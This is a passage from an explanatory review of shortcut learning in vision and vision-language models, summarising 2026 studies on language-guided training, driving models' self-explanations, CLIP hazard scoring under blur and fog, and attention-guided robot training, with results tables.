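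The gaps remained when the researchers told the models to ignore misleading backgrounds, and even when they named the strongest cue. A simple classifier fitted to image features alone had a similar gap of about six points, so at least part of the shortcut arises in the image encoder, before the language model receives anything. Those encoders also contain the camera traces described earlier.

### Adding a language model to ordinary training

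Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, asked whether language can help a network that learns from labelled images alone. Their explicit method adds a penalty to the usual loss:

(1/N²) ‖S_v − S_l‖²

S_v contains the similarity between the network's features for every pair of the N images in a batch, and S_l contains the similarity between their class descriptions, as measured by a language model. The implicit method places a frozen block from a language model between the image encoder and the classifier, without an extra penalty.

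| Test | Standard | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, one tint per class in training | 16.5% | 18.2% | 18.5% |
| Women who aren't blond | 27.7% | 47.7% | 53.8% |
| Blond men | 56.4% | 68.3% | 69.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 77.0% | 83.5% | 86.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |

The gains on hair colour were large, but on Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group remained very low, and the accuracy gap between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land grew slightly. Le and colleagues reached 84% accuracy on waterbirds on land with balanced backgrounds and a network of similar size, though the two studies may have differed in other ways.

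Under the explicit penalty, every image in a class gets the same description, so a network that identifies the class by its tint can still match the descriptions perfectly. The descriptions convey that cats resemble dogs but not that the tint is irrelevant. The implicit method's advantage may come partly from its different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Gowda and colleagues tested only classifiers and left object detection to later work.

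### Driving models that explain themselves

Some developers train driving models to state their reasons, hoping that a model that can explain an accident will attend to its cause. This approach relies on the model's explanations, unlike CausalVAD, which tries to remove spurious links inside the planner. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, by Oh and Lee, tests whether those explanations are related to the scene.

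They trained five open models, with one to seven billion weights, on accident videos. Each model had to report whether there was an accident and whether its own car was involved, describe the scene, and choose to stop, slow down or keep going. Before deciding, a second version of each model also had to state what would have prevented the accident. The table compares the versions without and with this counterfactual reasoning. The last column averages the two accuracies, so guessing gives 50%.

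| Model | Accidents recognised | Accident-free videos recognised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 47.5% → 60.3% | 64.4% → 50.6% | 56.0% → 55.5% |
| InternVL2-2B | 38.8% → 54.3% | 74.1% → 66.1% | 56.5% → 60.2% |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 53.1% → 56.1% | 65.9% → 63.2% | 59.5% → 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 60.9% → 75.6% | 49.4% → 32.6% | 55.2% → 54.1% |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 47.9% → 72.3% | 53.3% → 28.7% | 50.6% → 50.5% |

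The reasoning led four of the five models to answer "accident" more often but didn't make them better at telling accidents from ordinary driving. Their decisions also became more cautious. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy rose from 21.7% to 45.7% on "stop" cases but fell from 59.3% to 45.1% on "keep going" cases. The shift persisted after reinforcement learning.

Oh and Lee then masked objects in frames from before the collision. People changed their decision mostly when the mask hid the cause of the accident. With counterfactual reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed its decision in 52% of cases when the mask hid the cause, 55% when it hid an irrelevant object and 52% when it hid background. Without the reasoning, all three figures were about 46%. The reasoning also made little difference to how much the model's attention overlapped with the objects that caused the accidents. Some of these changes may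 be noise, since models that barely recognise accidents may change their answer after any edit. But the masking test provides no evidence that the stated reasons depend on the scene.

It is less certain whether learned associations with words cause this caution. Oh and Lee added either warnings or harmless text to videos of normal driving. If words about danger triggered the caution, warnings should have had more effect. But the reasoning version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B stopped or slowed needlessly in 72% of videos with warnings and 79% with harmless text, compared with 69% with no added text. They accept that associations with danger words alone can't explain the shift. A simpler possibility is that the model learned to expect accidents because its reasoning exercises were about accidents.

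The same training style can still improve a driving score. On a separate set of ordinary drives, a model trained with counterfactual reasoning moved sideways by half a metre or more in 1.9% of cases, compared with 6.6% without it. In cases where the human driver moved sideways that far, the figures were 5.6% with counterfactual reasoning and 18.9% without it. A model that rarely turns can have a low average error on recorded drives for the same reason that Ego-MLP, the planner without cameras, can.

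### Hazard scores in fog, blur and low light

Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, used CLIP without further training to score how dangerous a road scene looks:

Λ(x) = (best match with a hazard phrase) − (best match with a safe phrase)

The hazard phrases include "a cyclist in the lane" and "an emergency vehicle with flashing lights", and the safe ones include "a clear lane ahead". A score above zero counts as a hazard. Richards took 2,000 images from BDD100K, degraded them in seven ways at five strengths, and counted how often the classification changed.

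| Change to the image | Hazard became safe | Safe became hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 20.1% | 4.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Low light | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| JPEG compression | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| Fog | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Lower resolution | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| Part of the image covered | 2.5% | 15.3% |

Blur and darkness mostly made the model stop detecting hazards it had detected before, while covering part of the image mostly made it report new ones. Fog did both about equally. Changes in CLIP's overall description of the image predicted these reversals only moderately well, so a developer who monitors only that description could miss them.

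The images had no labels for real hazards, so a changed output isn't necessarily an error. The study also doesn't establish that a model used a shortcut, because blur can destroy a cyclist's outline, which would make any model do worse.

### Training a robot to look at the right things

If neither scale nor stated reasons direct a model to the right part of an image, engineers can try to guide it there. In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) used examples supplied by people to train a small network to mark the parts of an image that matter for a task, such as the robot's gripper and the mug it has to pick up. While a larger robot model learns the task, an extra penalty pushes its attention towards the marked regions. Once trained, the robot model receives the full image and no longer needs the markings.

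In simulation, the researchers tested four models on eight tasks, first without and then with three to five irrelevant objects scattered on the table. The success rate of one model, π0.5, at stacking blocks among these objects rose from 61% to 88%, and its success rate at a kitchen task rose from 22% to 59%. On a real robot, they ran five tasks 30 times each with unfamiliar distractions, and successes rose from 40 to 80 out of 150. Without the distractions, success rose by 6 to 10 percentage points per task.

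This is good evidence that attention to irrelevant objects had caused many of the failures. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether the method would help a car. They warn that it may fail where relevance is ambiguous or objects are heavily hidden, conditions that are common in city driving. Masks that left out a parked ice-cream van, or the billboard around a pictured stop sign, would train the car to ignore things that a careful driver uses.

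The masks would also not stop a model from relying on a cue on the object itself, because any mask that includes a breakdown truck includes its amber lights. In driving, the method is therefore most promising for excluding things that never matter, such as reflections in the windscreen, and for use on training images in which an annotator can mark every possible hazard.

### What scale leaves in place and what language adds

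Scale helps most with correlations that vary across web images, and with large, clear objects. It helps much less when the object is small or when the correlation exists in the real world. For example, billions of photographs still show more polar bears on snow than on grass. Scale also doesn't reliably remove shortcuts created by accidents of data collection. A watermark that led ImageNet networks to predict "carton" also misled models trained on captioned web images.

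Models that use language can make errors that an ordinary classifier has less opportunity to make. *From What to How* identified more than 220 failures in CLIP, including confusion over words with two meanings, such as "crane", and compound names, such as "Egyptian cat". Writing in the image also misled it. CLIP did significantly worse than linear classifiers on ambiguous words and on writing, although larger models and fuller descriptions helped. Writing is a particularly common cue on roads, where it appears on lorries and advertisements.

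Models can also use the wording of a question as a shortcut. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reported that large models lost little accuracy when up to 75% of the visual evidence was hidden, and that hints in the wording helped GPT-4o disproportionately. A tester who asks a driving model "Is the vehicle ahead showing hazard lights?" should therefore repeat the question with the lights edited out of the picture, then ask about the original picture without mentioning lights.
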